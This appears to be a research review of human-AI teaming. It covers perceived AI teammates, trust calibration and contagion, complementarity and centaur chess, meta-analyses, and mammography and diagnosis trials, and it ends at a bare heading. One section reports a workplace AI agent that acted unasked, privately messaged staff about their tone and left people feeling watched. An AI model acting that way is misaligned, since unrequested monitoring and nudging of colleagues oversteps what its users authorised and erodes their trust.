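Experiments that change only what people believe about a human partner can separate the effects of perception from those of the machine. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* (Musick et al., 2021) studied 46 teams doing a simulated task. Every member was human, but in two of the conditions the researchers led participants to believe that one or more of their teammates were AI. In interviews afterwards, participants described their teamwork differently depending on the condition, presumably because of what they believed about their teammates. But interviews record how people describe a team, and someone who thinks a teammate is a machine is likely to describe it as one, however the two worked together.

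*Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition* measured both people's perception of their team and a property of the team itself. Believing that a teammate was artificial changed people's perception of how well the team was thinking together, but had no significant effect on how similar the members' mental models were. This kind of result would support Cohen and colleagues' argument, because the perception changed and a property of the team apparently did not. But similar mental models are only one such property, and a supporter of interactive team cognition would also ask whether the members worked together differently. The drone crews who wrongly believed their pilot was a computer made more suggestions, but the increase was not significant overall, so it does not settle the question.

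James Walliser's doctoral dissertation, *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents*, provides better evidence that perceptions affect interaction. In its first experiment, people who considered their partner a teammate felt better about the work and behaved better towards the partner than people who considered it a tool, whether the partner was human or autonomous. According to *Two Many Cooks* (2021), a study of communication in a cooking game, Walliser and colleagues found in 2019 that people communicated less with autonomous teammates than with human ones. Teamness requires exchange between members, so it would fall if a perception made people communicate less.

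Better behaviour does not guarantee better team performance. Cohen and colleagues cite Walliser's 2019 work and Tokadlı and Dorneich's work as mixed evidence on whether teams perform better when people see AI as a teammate.

Most other experiments compare a human member with an AI member. RC Trust's *When AI joins a team team dynamics change* describes a brainstorming study in which either a person or an AI system joined each small team as a third member. The teams with an AI reported lower cohesion and less of a sense of "we". PsyPost's *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size study finds* covers two similar experiments. In the first, people in the role of designer identified slightly less with their team when their teammate was an AI, but the teams performed equally well. The second, with 318 participants, also found no difference in performance. People can evidently feel less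 like a team without doing worse at the task, which supports treating perceptions of the team separately from its performance.

Comparisons of this kind can't isolate the effect of perception when the AI also behaves differently from a person. A July 2026 experiment by Nia Nixon and colleagues, which Graffius describes, has the same problem. It compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students, all discussing a mountain rescue for 18 minutes. The AI had a name, "Clever Lamarr", and the persona of a fellow team member. Any difference in how the students talked to each other could come from the persona, from what the AI wrote, or from having one fewer person in the conversation. A third set of teams, with the same AI presented as a plain writing aid, would have helped to separate these explanations.

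### An AI "teammate" at work

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large technology company put an AI agent, called Team Agent, into more than 20 of its teams. The agent had its own account and took part in group chats and shared documents. It could schedule meetings, file software bugs and summarise discussions, often without being asked. It also sent people private messages about their tone. Its designers gave it a friendly manner so that people would treat it as a teammate.

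Over five months, the teams and the agent exchanged more than 41,000 messages. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, including some who liked the agent and some who did not. The interviewees disagreed about what it was. One team gave it a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul". A manager refused to call it a teammate, explaining, "My teammates are humans". Others called it a talkative intern, a failing apprentice or a puppy.

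One exchange shows how quickly people can anthropomorphize an agent. In a group chat, an engineering lead told the agent to stop talking. The agent replied privately that, as a team member, it would have preferred to hear this in private. A colleague who saw the message concluded, "It has a feeling." The reply is poor evidence of a feeling because the designers had instructed the agent to be sociable, but it still changed what the colleague believed about it.

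In the interviews, participants also described changes in how people dealt with each other. One reported a "bystander effect": when someone asked for help in the group chat and the agent answered, colleagues assumed the problem was being handled and kept quiet, even though the agent was not helping. Another felt obliged to sound positive all the time in case the agent complained. A third suspected the team was using its chat less. Some people moved sensitive conversations into private chats that the agent could not read.

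These reports are the best reason to think that critics of the word "teammate" are not just confusing perceptions with team properties. If colleagues stop answering each other because they see the agent's reply as a teammate's help, that perception has made them less interdependent. The retreat to private chats also suggests that perceptions can change how a team works. Qadri and colleagues note that the agent gathered and stored data in much the same way as the company's email and chat systems, but people felt watched because the agent took part as if it were a colleague.

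Both changes could have other explanations. An automatic reply that nobody could mistake for a colleague's might also make people think that someone was dealing with a request. The private messages about tone would probably have annoyed people whatever the agent's persona. The evidence is also what a few people remembered or suspected, and 11 of the 17 participants were software engineers at a company keen on AI. The authors all work at Google and include the agent's developers, although separate researchers ran the interviews and the analysis.

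Qadri and colleagues conclude that neither "tool" nor "teammate" fits, and propose treating such agents as a new kind of "non-human organizational actor". This term doesn't imply that the agent is a colleague, but using it would not settle whether the agent's friendly manner caused the trouble. The company could test this by giving half the teams a version of the agent with the same abilities but an impersonal manner, then checking the message logs to see whether people in those teams answered each other's requests for help more often than people in the other teams.

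## Trust in the AI, trust in the team and trust as a team property

People can trust an AI system without seeing it as a teammate, as pilots do with an autopilot, or see it as a teammate but trust it very little, as an officer might with a careless trainee. Research on trust in human-AI teams covers one person's trust in the AI system, one person's trust in the whole team, and the pattern of trust among all the members. Researchers have used "team trust" for both of the last two, which makes their results hard to compare.

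### What it means to trust an AI system

The usual definition of trust, which the National Academies committee adopted, comes from a 2004 paper by Lee and See. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. An officer would not need to trust the face-matching software if they could see for certain whether two pictures showed the same person, or if mistakes had no consequences for them.

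*Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is what the officer believes about the software, and reliance is what the officer does with its results. The paper also separates the belief that a system can do its job from the belief that it will act in the user's interest. The second belief can apply to software because people often judge an AI system partly by the company behind it. An officer could reasonably wonder whether the manufacturer chose the threshold to catch impostors or to keep the queue short.

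Calibration means matching trust to how trustworthy the system is. People who trust a system too much use it where it does badly, and people who trust it too little ignore it where it does well. Suppose the software is right about 99 travellers in 100 in good light but only 90 in 100 when the sun is low. An officer who always assumes it is 95 percent accurate trusts it too little in good light and too much when the sun is low.

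Good calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions. The committee cites studies in which calibration alone was not enough to improve performance, and notes that calibration makes no difference if the person and the system do well and badly on the same cases. For example, knowing that the software confuses sisters is of little help to an officer who confuses them too.

The committee also suspects that distrust is more than low trust. An officer who thinks the software is weak in low sun will doubt some of its results, while one who thinks someone has hacked it will look for signs of tampering in all of them. On a single scale from trust to distrust, both officers might give the same rating.

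### An officer, a supervisor and the software

Suppose a checkpoint team consists of a supervisor, an officer and the face-matching software. The supervisor trusts the officer, who caught impostors for years before the airport bought the software. The supervisor also trusts the software, which did well in tests. But the supervisor does not trust the officer and the software working together, because the officer has become complacent and now approves every "match" within a second.

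The supervisor's trust in the officer and in the software separately did not determine their trust in this combination. They could also have trusted the combination more than either one alone, if the officer and the software usually caught each other's mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues use "trust in the team" for one person's attitude to the team as a whole, and "emergent team trust" for how the members trust one another, as a phenomenon of the whole team. Suppose the supervisor starts rechecking the travellers whom the officer and the software have passed. The officer notices and looks even less carefully, expecting the supervisor to catch any mistakes. The supervisor then finds more mistakes and rechecks more travellers. In a survey, the supervisor would report low trust in the officer's work and the officer would report high trust in the supervisor, but neither answer would show that the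 two attitudes are reinforcing each other.

The software is also part of this team, but it has no attitudes that a survey could measure. Tielman and colleagues use "artificial trust" for an AI system's internal estimate of how far it can rely on a teammate. A more capable system might use such an estimate to send blurred pictures to the officer who handles them best. Some researchers object that only people can trust, and officers may not like a machine rating them. But to study emergent team trust, it may be enough to record whom the system relies on and when.

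### Surveys and averages

Averaging members' ratings can hide the pattern of trust in a team. Suppose two nurses and a doctor rate their trust in each other from 1 to 5. In one team, everyone gives everyone a 3. In another, the nurses give each other a 5, while they and the doctor give each other a 2. Both teams average 3, but in the second, a nurse might act on a warning from the other nurse and ignore the same warning from the doctor. Cohen and colleagues advise caution with averages because teamness concerns patterns of different contributions rather than amounts of the same thing, but they do not rule averages out.

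The wording of the survey is another problem. If researchers ask officers how much they trust "your team", some will think only of their human colleagues. If researchers add that the team includes the software, the survey may lead officers to think of the software as a teammate, and repeating it every week could strengthen the effect. Researchers could reduce the problem by naming each member and each combination instead of using the word "team", and by surveying only some of the officers each week.

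Calling an AI a teammate can also affect how much people trust it. Cohen and colleagues asked in 2023 whether people judge an AI system's trustworthiness differently when researchers present it as a teammate. In a later online experiment, 778 people worked in real time with a commercial language model, and those introduced to it as a teammate trusted it more than those introduced to it as a tool. A survey that calls the AI a teammate could therefore increase the trust it is supposed to measure, although a few words in a questionnaire probably have less effect than a full introduction.

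### Why agreement is weak evidence

Watching what people do avoids these problems with wording, but it measures reliance rather than trust. Suppose an officer accepts the software's result for 396 of 400 travellers, but would have reached the same result alone for 392 of those 396. Only the other eight travellers provide any evidence of trust. The officer accepted the software's result for four of them and overruled it for the other four. The agreement rate is 99 percent, but the officer switched to the software's answer in only half of the disagreements.

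Even these four switches may have causes other than trust. The queue may have been long, or the officer may have felt unsure of their own eyesight or feared blame for overruling the machine. Lee and See describe trust as one of several influences on reliance, along with self-confidence and workload. In a larger team, a member may also carry out a joint decision out of politeness or obedience. Tielman and colleagues therefore advise against measuring reliance and calling it trust, unless a study explicitly defines trust as behaviour.

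The National Academies committee also suggests looking at cooperation, especially whether a member helps a teammate even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. For example, a checkpoint officer might spend twenty seconds telling the software why a picture was poor while the queue grew, if the software could use that information. This would be better evidence of trust than pressing "approve", because approving is also the quickest option.

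### Trust in teams with a supposed AI member

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, ran the two experiments on team size that PsyPost covered. In the first, 247 pairs of students planned a fitness app by text chat, one as the designer and the other as the software developer, and each had information the other needed. A student always played the developer, but the researchers presented the developer as an AI in some pairs. All the developers had practised the same factual style of writing, so any difference probably came mainly from what people believed about their partner.

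| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Pairs with a supposed AI | All-human pairs | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's trust in the partner's competence and reliability | 3.95 | 4.25 | Yes |
| Designer's emotional trust in the partner | 3.40 | 3.51 | No |
| Designer's trust in the team | 3.80 | 4.00 | No |
| Software developer's trust in the designer | 3.57 | 3.85 | Yes |

The designers trusted a supposed AI somewhat less, mainly because they thought it less trustworthy. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (2024), Georganta and Ulfert asked 127 people to imagine a new teammate, and emotional trust was lower when that teammate was an AI. The designers did not clearly show this difference in emotional trust after working with their partner, so trust in imagined teammates may be a poor guide to trust in real ones.

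The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that the students who played the AI trusted their partners less than other software developers did, although they knew these partners were human. Perhaps the designers were colder to a partner they thought was a machine, and the students playing it noticed. If so, one member's belief affected another member's trust through their conversation. But playing a machine may make people feel like outsiders however their partner treats them. Georganta and Ulfert saved the chat messages, so someone could check whether the designers wrote differently to a supposed AI.

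The second experiment had 106 teams of three, with a marketing expert as the extra member. Trust in the team was about the same whether or not the software developer was supposedly an AI. Georganta and Ulfert conclude that team trust develops similarly in both kinds of team.

That conclusion is too strong. Each team's score was the average of the designer's and the marketing expert's ratings of their trust in the team. But only about 11 percent of the variation in these ratings was between teams, which was not significantly more than zero, so teammates hardly agreed more than people from different teams did.

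Georganta and Ulfert justified the averaging with another index, which compares members' agreement with what random answers would produce, and found a value of 0.88, well above the usual minimum of 0.70. However, the average rating was 4.25 out of 5, so nearly everyone gave similar, high ratings, and people from different teams would probably have scored well on this index too.

The averages are therefore poor evidence of a shared team state, and they don't show whether an AI member changes emergent team trust. The experiment does suggest that a supposed AI member has no large effect on individuals' trust in their team. A moderate reduction remains possible, since the correlation between having an AI member and trust in the team could plausibly be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.15.

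### How trust spreads

Network models represent each team member as a point and each member's trust in another as an arrow, which may be strong or weak. Researchers can then follow how a change in one arrow affects the others. If the officer stops trusting the software and complains to the supervisor, the supervisor may stop trusting it too, without having seen it make a mistake.

In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had each worked in a three-member human-AI team where a human or AI teammate expressed trust or distrust in an AI teammate. The interviews suggest that such opinions spread more readily when the person hearing them trusts the teammate who expresses them. Interviews can reveal why people think they changed their minds, but they cannot establish how often or how much trust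 spreads. Duan et al. also studied how trust spreads between connected teams and found that people favoured sources from their own team.

*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) provides more quantitative evidence from an online experiment and an observational study. In both, a human teammate's trust in an AI strongly predicted the participant's own trust in it, but not when the participant considered the human teammate less trustworthy. In the observational study, the two people may have independently drawn the same conclusion from the AI's behaviour. *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) avoided this problem by scripting the teammate's opinion in a game with 42 participants, an AI and a confederate who expressed high, neutral or low trust. The study looked for signs of spreading trust in how similar people's wording became.

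Listening to a trustworthy colleague is sensible, but an honest and experienced officer can still be wrong about new software. If the officer's opinion spreads through the team, a survey will show strong agreement. The supervisor may take this as confirmation, but six people who got their opinion from one colleague provide no more evidence about the software than that colleague does.

Network models of trust are of little use for pairs, and most decision support involves a pair. A team of three has six possible arrows of trust between members, but a pair has only two, and no third member through whom trust could spread. At the ordinary checkpoint, the software forms no estimate of the officer, so the only arrow is the officer's trust in the AI.

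Still, a pair at work is rarely isolated. Forty officers may use the same software on different lanes and discuss it during breaks. The National Academies committee thinks that reputation and gossip may become more important to trust as AI systems gain autonomy. A network model of all forty officers could show how a bad morning on lane 3 affects trust on lane 9.

### Trust and language

An experiment published in February 2026 came closer to observing a team-level pattern. Forty-four people worked in pairs, and each pair flew simulated reconnaissance missions with an artificial pilot. The researchers counted how often people spoke of the pilot as a person and how often as an object, then compared these counts with questionnaire responses about trust and anthropomorphism and with the team's performance.

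People who used more personifying language did not trust the pilot more or think it more human-like, which is consistent with ethopoeia. People who used more objectifying language found the pilot less trustworthy and less human-like. Neither kind of language was related to performance. If the result holds elsewhere, an officer who starts calling the software "that thing" may have lost some trust in it, while calling it "she" reveals little about the officer's trust.

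Over time, the two people in a pair became more alike in how much they personified the pilot and how much they trusted it. This could be emergent team trust, with each person's attitude influencing the other's. But they might also have converged without influencing each other, because both were watching the same pilot and saw the same mistakes. Researchers could test which explanation is right by comparing real pairs with pairs made up of people from different teams whose pilots had performed similarly.

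### A week at the checkpoint

In the feedback loop that Cohen and colleagues propose, trust is one of the perceptions that depend on earlier teamness and affect later teamness.

Teamness and trust can increase each other. On Monday, when the sun is low, the officer and the system discuss three blurred pictures and each time reach an answer that neither had alone. By the end of the shift she trusts the system more with such pictures, so on Tuesday she consults it sooner and tells it more, and they reach six such answers.

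By Wednesday she trusts the system so much that she accepts its second answer without looking at the new picture. She and the system exchange as many messages as before, but they are less of a team because she no longer contributes to the answers, even though her trust is still rising.

On Thursday the system confidently matches a woman with her sister's passport, and the officer's colleague catches the mistake. One failure usually affects trust more than one success, according to the National Academies committee. The officer stops consulting the system, and on Friday she looks only at its one-word results. The system is still good with blurred pictures, but she no longer sees anything that could restore her trust.

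The direction of the effect therefore depends on how much trust there already is, because a little more trust can start a conversation but too much can end it. Cohen and colleagues do not specify when trust should raise or lower teamness. This makes the loop hard to refute, because almost any change in trust that followed a change in teamness would fit, and vice versa.

Passport officers also rarely learn whether they were right, because they usually don't find out when an impostor gets through. An officer's trust in the AI may therefore grow because their conversations go smoothly, whether or not its answers are correct. According to ASU News' *This ASU professor worked with AI before it was cool* (2026), Cooke's team found that people often trust AI teammates too much and adapt to them even when they perform poorly. If so, growing trust could reinforce a bad way of working as easily as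 a good one.

### Testing the loop

To test the loop, researchers would have to measure teamness and trust repeatedly in the same officers. They could estimate teamness from the sampled cases in which each party first answers alone, and measure trust with a few questions at the end of some shifts. Teamness on one day should predict a change in trust by the next, and trust should predict a change in teamness over the same interval. Both predictions would have to hold after controlling for the system's accuracy, because an accurate system might increase trust and encourage conversation without either affecting the other.

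Experiments could test each half of the loop separately. To test whether teamness affects trust, the airport could let some officers question the system and give others equally accurate results with no chance to reply. To test whether trust affects teamness, it could tell some officers about the system's real successes and others about its real failures, then compare how they worked with it. If trust changed but the way officers worked with the system did not, trust would not be affecting teamness and there would be no loop.

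No published study seems to have tested the whole loop. In the experiment with 778 people, the teammate label also made their messages to the language model more positive, but positive messages are not the same as interdependence. Georganta and Ulfert measured trust three times within a session but did not measure teamness. The study of language found that people's trust converged, but it can't establish the cause.

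Cohen has since gone further, calling trustworthiness "a property of the collective as a whole" in an essay for Small Wars Journal (2026). This is a different claim from the loop because it concerns whether the officer and the software together deserve trust. Someone could judge that from their joint errors without asking whether they trust each other.

The closest thing to a test is Cooke and Cohen's project on face matching and baggage screening, described in CAOE's *CHIMERAS*. The US Department of Homeland Security funds the work through CAOE, a research centre at Arizona State. The project varies whether the person or the AI decides first and what explanations the AI gives, and examines how their interaction changes over time. The researchers also plan tests at airports. If they also measured the screeners' trust after each session, they could test at least half of the loop at the kind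 of checkpoint that Cohen and colleagues had in mind.

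## Whether people and AI decide better together

Tests at airports could also show whether a screener and an AI system make better decisions together than either would alone. In hundreds of experiments, people working with AI have done better on average than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### Complementarity and a weaker result

Complementarity is the case in which people and AI together perform better than the best of them alone. A weaker result, which researchers often call augmentation, is that they perform better than the person alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, write the two as differences, where P is performance, H the person, A the AI and H+A the two together:

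augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

Complementarity means that the second difference is above zero. (This synergy is a gain in performance, unlike the synergistic information of partial information decomposition.)

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person can easily achieve augmentation by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are. An officer who copied the face-matching system every time would become as accurate as the system while contributing nothing. Augmentation is the weaker result, but it still matters where the law requires a person to decide, because using the AI alone is not an option.

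*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) identifies two sources of complementarity. The person and the AI may have different information, as when a traveller tells the officer about recent jaw surgery. They may also have different abilities, so the software might distinguish two sisters whom the officer confuses. These differences only create an opportunity for better decisions, because somebody still has to work out whether the officer or the software is right about a particular traveller.

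Neither complementarity nor augmentation proves that a person and an AI are a team. Under rule A, the officer and the system scored higher together than either did alone, but they never interacted. They did work as a team under rule B, and scored slightly lower than the system alone. A team can lose accuracy because its members' mistakes become less independent when they interact. If the system states a wrong answer with high confidence, the officer may give up a right one, and once they agree, neither is checking the other. To find out whether interaction produced a gain, researchers have to ask whether the gain would remain if the person and the AI could not respond to each other.

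### What happened in centaur chess

People who believe in human-AI teams often cite centaur chess, in which a person plays with the help of a chess program. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, tried it in 1998 in a match against Veselin Topalov. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. When each had a computer, they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

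The usual evidence that people and computers decide better together is a 2005 online "freestyle" chess tournament, which allowed any combination of the two. Two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, were eliminated before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The only machine left without human help then lost badly to a grandmaster who had a weaker computer, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Zackary Stephen and Steven Cramton, whose US ratings were 1381 and 1685, while grandmasters are usually rated about 2500. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer and strong players with a worse process.

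Stephen and Cramton described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from their own experience or because their programs agreed on them. Each man then explored different lines, and when one found something strong, they examined it together and compared the programs' evaluations. They knew which kinds of position each program judged badly, and they sometimes overruled all the programs. In the game that decided the final, they rejected the move that nearly every program preferred because another move would force their opponent's queen to a worse square.

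This is interaction of a sort, since the two men formed new questions from the programs' evaluations, and those questions determined what the programs analysed next. But the two men also won through preparation. Stephen had tested the opening of the deciding game in hundreds of computer games, and the surprise on move 16 came from a correspondence game he had found months before. The final was also close, with one win and three draws.

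The tournament did not include the two men's three computers playing without them, so it could not measure how much the men added. Hydra can't stand in for that comparison because it was a different program on different hardware. The 2005 result is therefore good evidence that people could still add something to chess programs at the time, but it gives little indication of how much.

Later tournaments gave less clear results. A team that relied on Hydra won in 2006 (ChessBase, *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, 2006). In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 participants in the main stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007), but it finished only sixth in the final about a week later. The winners were the programmer Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, both strong players, working with a computer (Nickel, *Rajlich wins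 Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

"Weak human" also misdescribes the 2005 winners, who were experts in working with chess programs. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players' results in ordinary, centaur and engine-only tournaments. Ordinary chess skill stopped predicting success once programs were involved. Success depended instead on skill at choosing, tuning and working with the programs, which was unrelated or even negatively related to ordinary chess skill. An airport should probably not assume that its best face-matchers will be the best at working with software.

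### Whether centaurs still beat engines

Chess programs are now so strong that a person can add little to their play. Jon Edwards won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, in which players have days for each move and may use any program. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he recalls using a new twelfth move, which he thought of and a computer confirmed, to beat the Russian champion in an event that began in 2017. Since then, he writes, strong events have regularly ended without any wins. One of his two wins in the world final came from a clerical error.

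Of the 136 games in that final, 119 were draws. The blog 200 Open Games (2023) set aside the games of a player who withdrew and one resignation in a level position, which also left 119 games. Only three of these had a winner, and two of the three were decided by one-move blunders.

In one game, Edwards did find a plan that he thought the programs could not find. He spent 37 moves manoeuvring until his opponent had to advance a pawn. Forcing the next advance would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules then allow a draw, so he gave up the plan and the game ended in a draw.

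The draws in the championship do not show whether a person with engines plays better than an engine alone, because every player was a person using engines. They are what we would expect if engines make almost no mistakes and people rarely affect the result. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that when a machine is much better than a person at a decision, the person has few chances to improve its choice and many chances to spoil it. They expect useful human work to move elsewhere, for example from choosing moves to choosing and configuring programs. Human-engine pairs probably no longer beat the best engines by a measurable margin.

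A simulation suggests that pairing still has some potential in principle. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired Leela, a strong chess engine, with Maia, a program that imitates human moves, and had a manager choose which of them would play each move. A perfect manager could have gained a good deal. A chess expert identified only a small part of the opportunities to gain, and a trained network did better than the expert. Leela and Maia never discussed a move, so any gain came from choosing well between them, as under rule A. Even a large gain would therefore not have been evidence of teamness.

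### The average of 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers compared results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

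The result depended on the task. In decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it did better (g = 0.19). The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Most high-stakes decision support consists of decision tasks, where the combination did worse.

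Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Combinations did better than either alone when the person was better (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, the AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. Working alone, people recognised 81 percent of birds, and with the AI they recognised 90 percent. They spotted 55 percent of fake hotel reviews alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone.

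Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. That is plausible for the bird task, but the review task has a simpler explanation. People were right about 55 percent of the reviews, which is close to guessing, so they had almost nothing to contribute.

Arithmetic also works against the person as the AI improves. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and a person who sees its answer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but spoils a share *w* of its right answers. The two together beat the AI only if

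c × (1 − a) > w × a

If the AI is right 80 percent of the time and the person corrects half its mistakes, the two together are more accurate than the AI alone as long as the person changes fewer than one in eight of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time and the person still corrects half its mistakes, that limit drops to one in 198.

These results are weak evidence about whether teams with high teamness decide well. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after the AI gave its input, much as at the ordinary checkpoint. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but it was based on only four effect sizes and could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because the better of two measured scores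 tends to be partly due to luck.

### Experiments with generative AI

In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and they will repeat the process as new papers appear. The analysis covers only generative AI, such as language models.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
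|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes, compared with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average g, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Effect sizes, compared with the better party alone | 370 | 171 |
| Average g, compared with the better party alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses found nearly the same results, although they share almost no studies. The results don't show that combinations have become worse, because the margins of error overlap and the newer loss shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The figure of 171 is more surprising, because most of the recent experiments never measured the AI alone and so could not have shown when the person made things worse.

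The automated method seems fairly reliable. A second AI agent, using a different company's model, checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no incorrect average, spread or sample size, although the researchers' own checks were small. A bigger limit is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than today's. Stronger models should outperform people alone by a wider margin, but they also make complementarity harder, as the arithmetic above shows.

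Human-AI combinations did better in both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is the best evidence so far that dividing the work helps more than giving both the same decision. It is weak evidence, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experimenters may have divided the work mainly in tasks that were easy to divide.

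### Advice compared with conversation

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann tried to separate the benefit of talking with an AI from the benefit of copying its answers. They analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and others while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people got 55.5 percent right, GPT-4o got 71 percent and Llama got 39 percent.

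After adjusting for question difficulty, GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama raised them by 16. With each model, people did better than either they or the model did alone, which is called complementarity. Copying Llama's answers cannot explain the gain with Llama, because it did worse than the average person. People also improved on questions that the model could not answer by itself.

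For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. The participants benefited when the AI was right, but did worse than people working alone on every question it got wrong.

This may be strong evidence that conversation produced the gain, but the two experiments also had different people, questions and AI systems. Rephrasing a question sometimes gets a right answer from a model that failed the first time, so some of the gain could come from extra attempts. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers could give everyone the same model and questions, let half of them reply to the model, and show the other half several independent answers to each question.

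Another finding makes interaction a more likely explanation. People whose messages showed that they were thinking about what information the AI had did better with it, although they were no better alone. When the same person did this more than usual, the AI's replies also improved. For example, a person who writes "you may not know that the friction here is zero" gives the model information it may lack. Riedl and Weidmann think that the models did not yet adapt to their users in the same way. If so, the exchanges had some teamness, but would have had more if the model had detected what its user misunderstood.

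GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are also old models. A current one would answer most of these questions correctly by itself, leaving people much less to add.

### Breast cancer screening

Experiments with real consequences are rarer. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. It compared AI-supported screening with ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each set of X-ray images. Radiologists detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and the false alarm rate was no higher with AI.

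The AI system and the radiologists hardly interacted. The system scored each woman's images for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, and the system marked suspicious areas for them. The radiologists could not question the system, and it did not change its marks in response to their opinions.

Part of the benefit therefore came from a good division of work. Interim results had already shown a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload. That happened because fewer images went to a second reader, which doesn't require the radiologists and the AI to be a team. The improvement in detection could have come from the AI's marks, from radiologists looking harder at images they knew were high-risk, or from both. A trial that gave some radiologists the scores without the marks would show how much each contributed.

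The trial showed augmentation, meaning that radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it. Because it did not include screening by AI alone, it could not test complementarity, which would require the combination to do better than either one alone. Two radiologists were still a reasonable comparison medically, since that was the alternative patients actually had.

The 80.5 percent detection rate also needs careful interpretation, because most of the improvement comes from additional cancers found at screening, a few of which might never have harmed the patient. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the ordinary group had 100 cancers, with 74 detected at screening and 26 appearing later, the AI group would have had about 23 later cancers. A detection rate of 80.5 percent would then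 mean that screening detected about 95 cancers in the AI group.

### Diagnosis with a language model

Letting people converse freely with an AI does not guarantee better decisions either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. All of them could use their usual references, and half could also chat freely with GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

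The doctors could have scored much higher by copying the model's answers, so they must often have kept their own answer when the model's was better. In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) describe ignoring the machine and relying on one's own judgement as a common way to settle a disagreement with it. The person then loses the machine's help when it is right, and learns nothing about when to rely on it.

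The comparison is flawed because the researchers wrote the prompt for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors wrote their own prompts, and some may have written poor ones. Poor prompting would still be evidence against the idea that access to a conversational AI is enough. People in Riedl and Weidmann's data also differed greatly in how well they used the AI. The study of intensive-care teams and their ventilator adds little to this question because no team worked without the ventilator.

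Military planning is harder to test, since nobody has a list of right answers. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) models combat simulation on chess centaurs (teams of a human and a program) and repeats Kasparov's observation that the human's role moved towards quality control as programs improved. Chess is an easier case than combat, because both players see the whole board and can check a program's advice by analysing further. A useful trial would measure the quality of the plans rather than how quickly the AI produces options. Staff officers, an AI system and the two together would plan the same operations, and judges would rate the plans without knowing who wrote them.

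### The Carnegie Mellon framework

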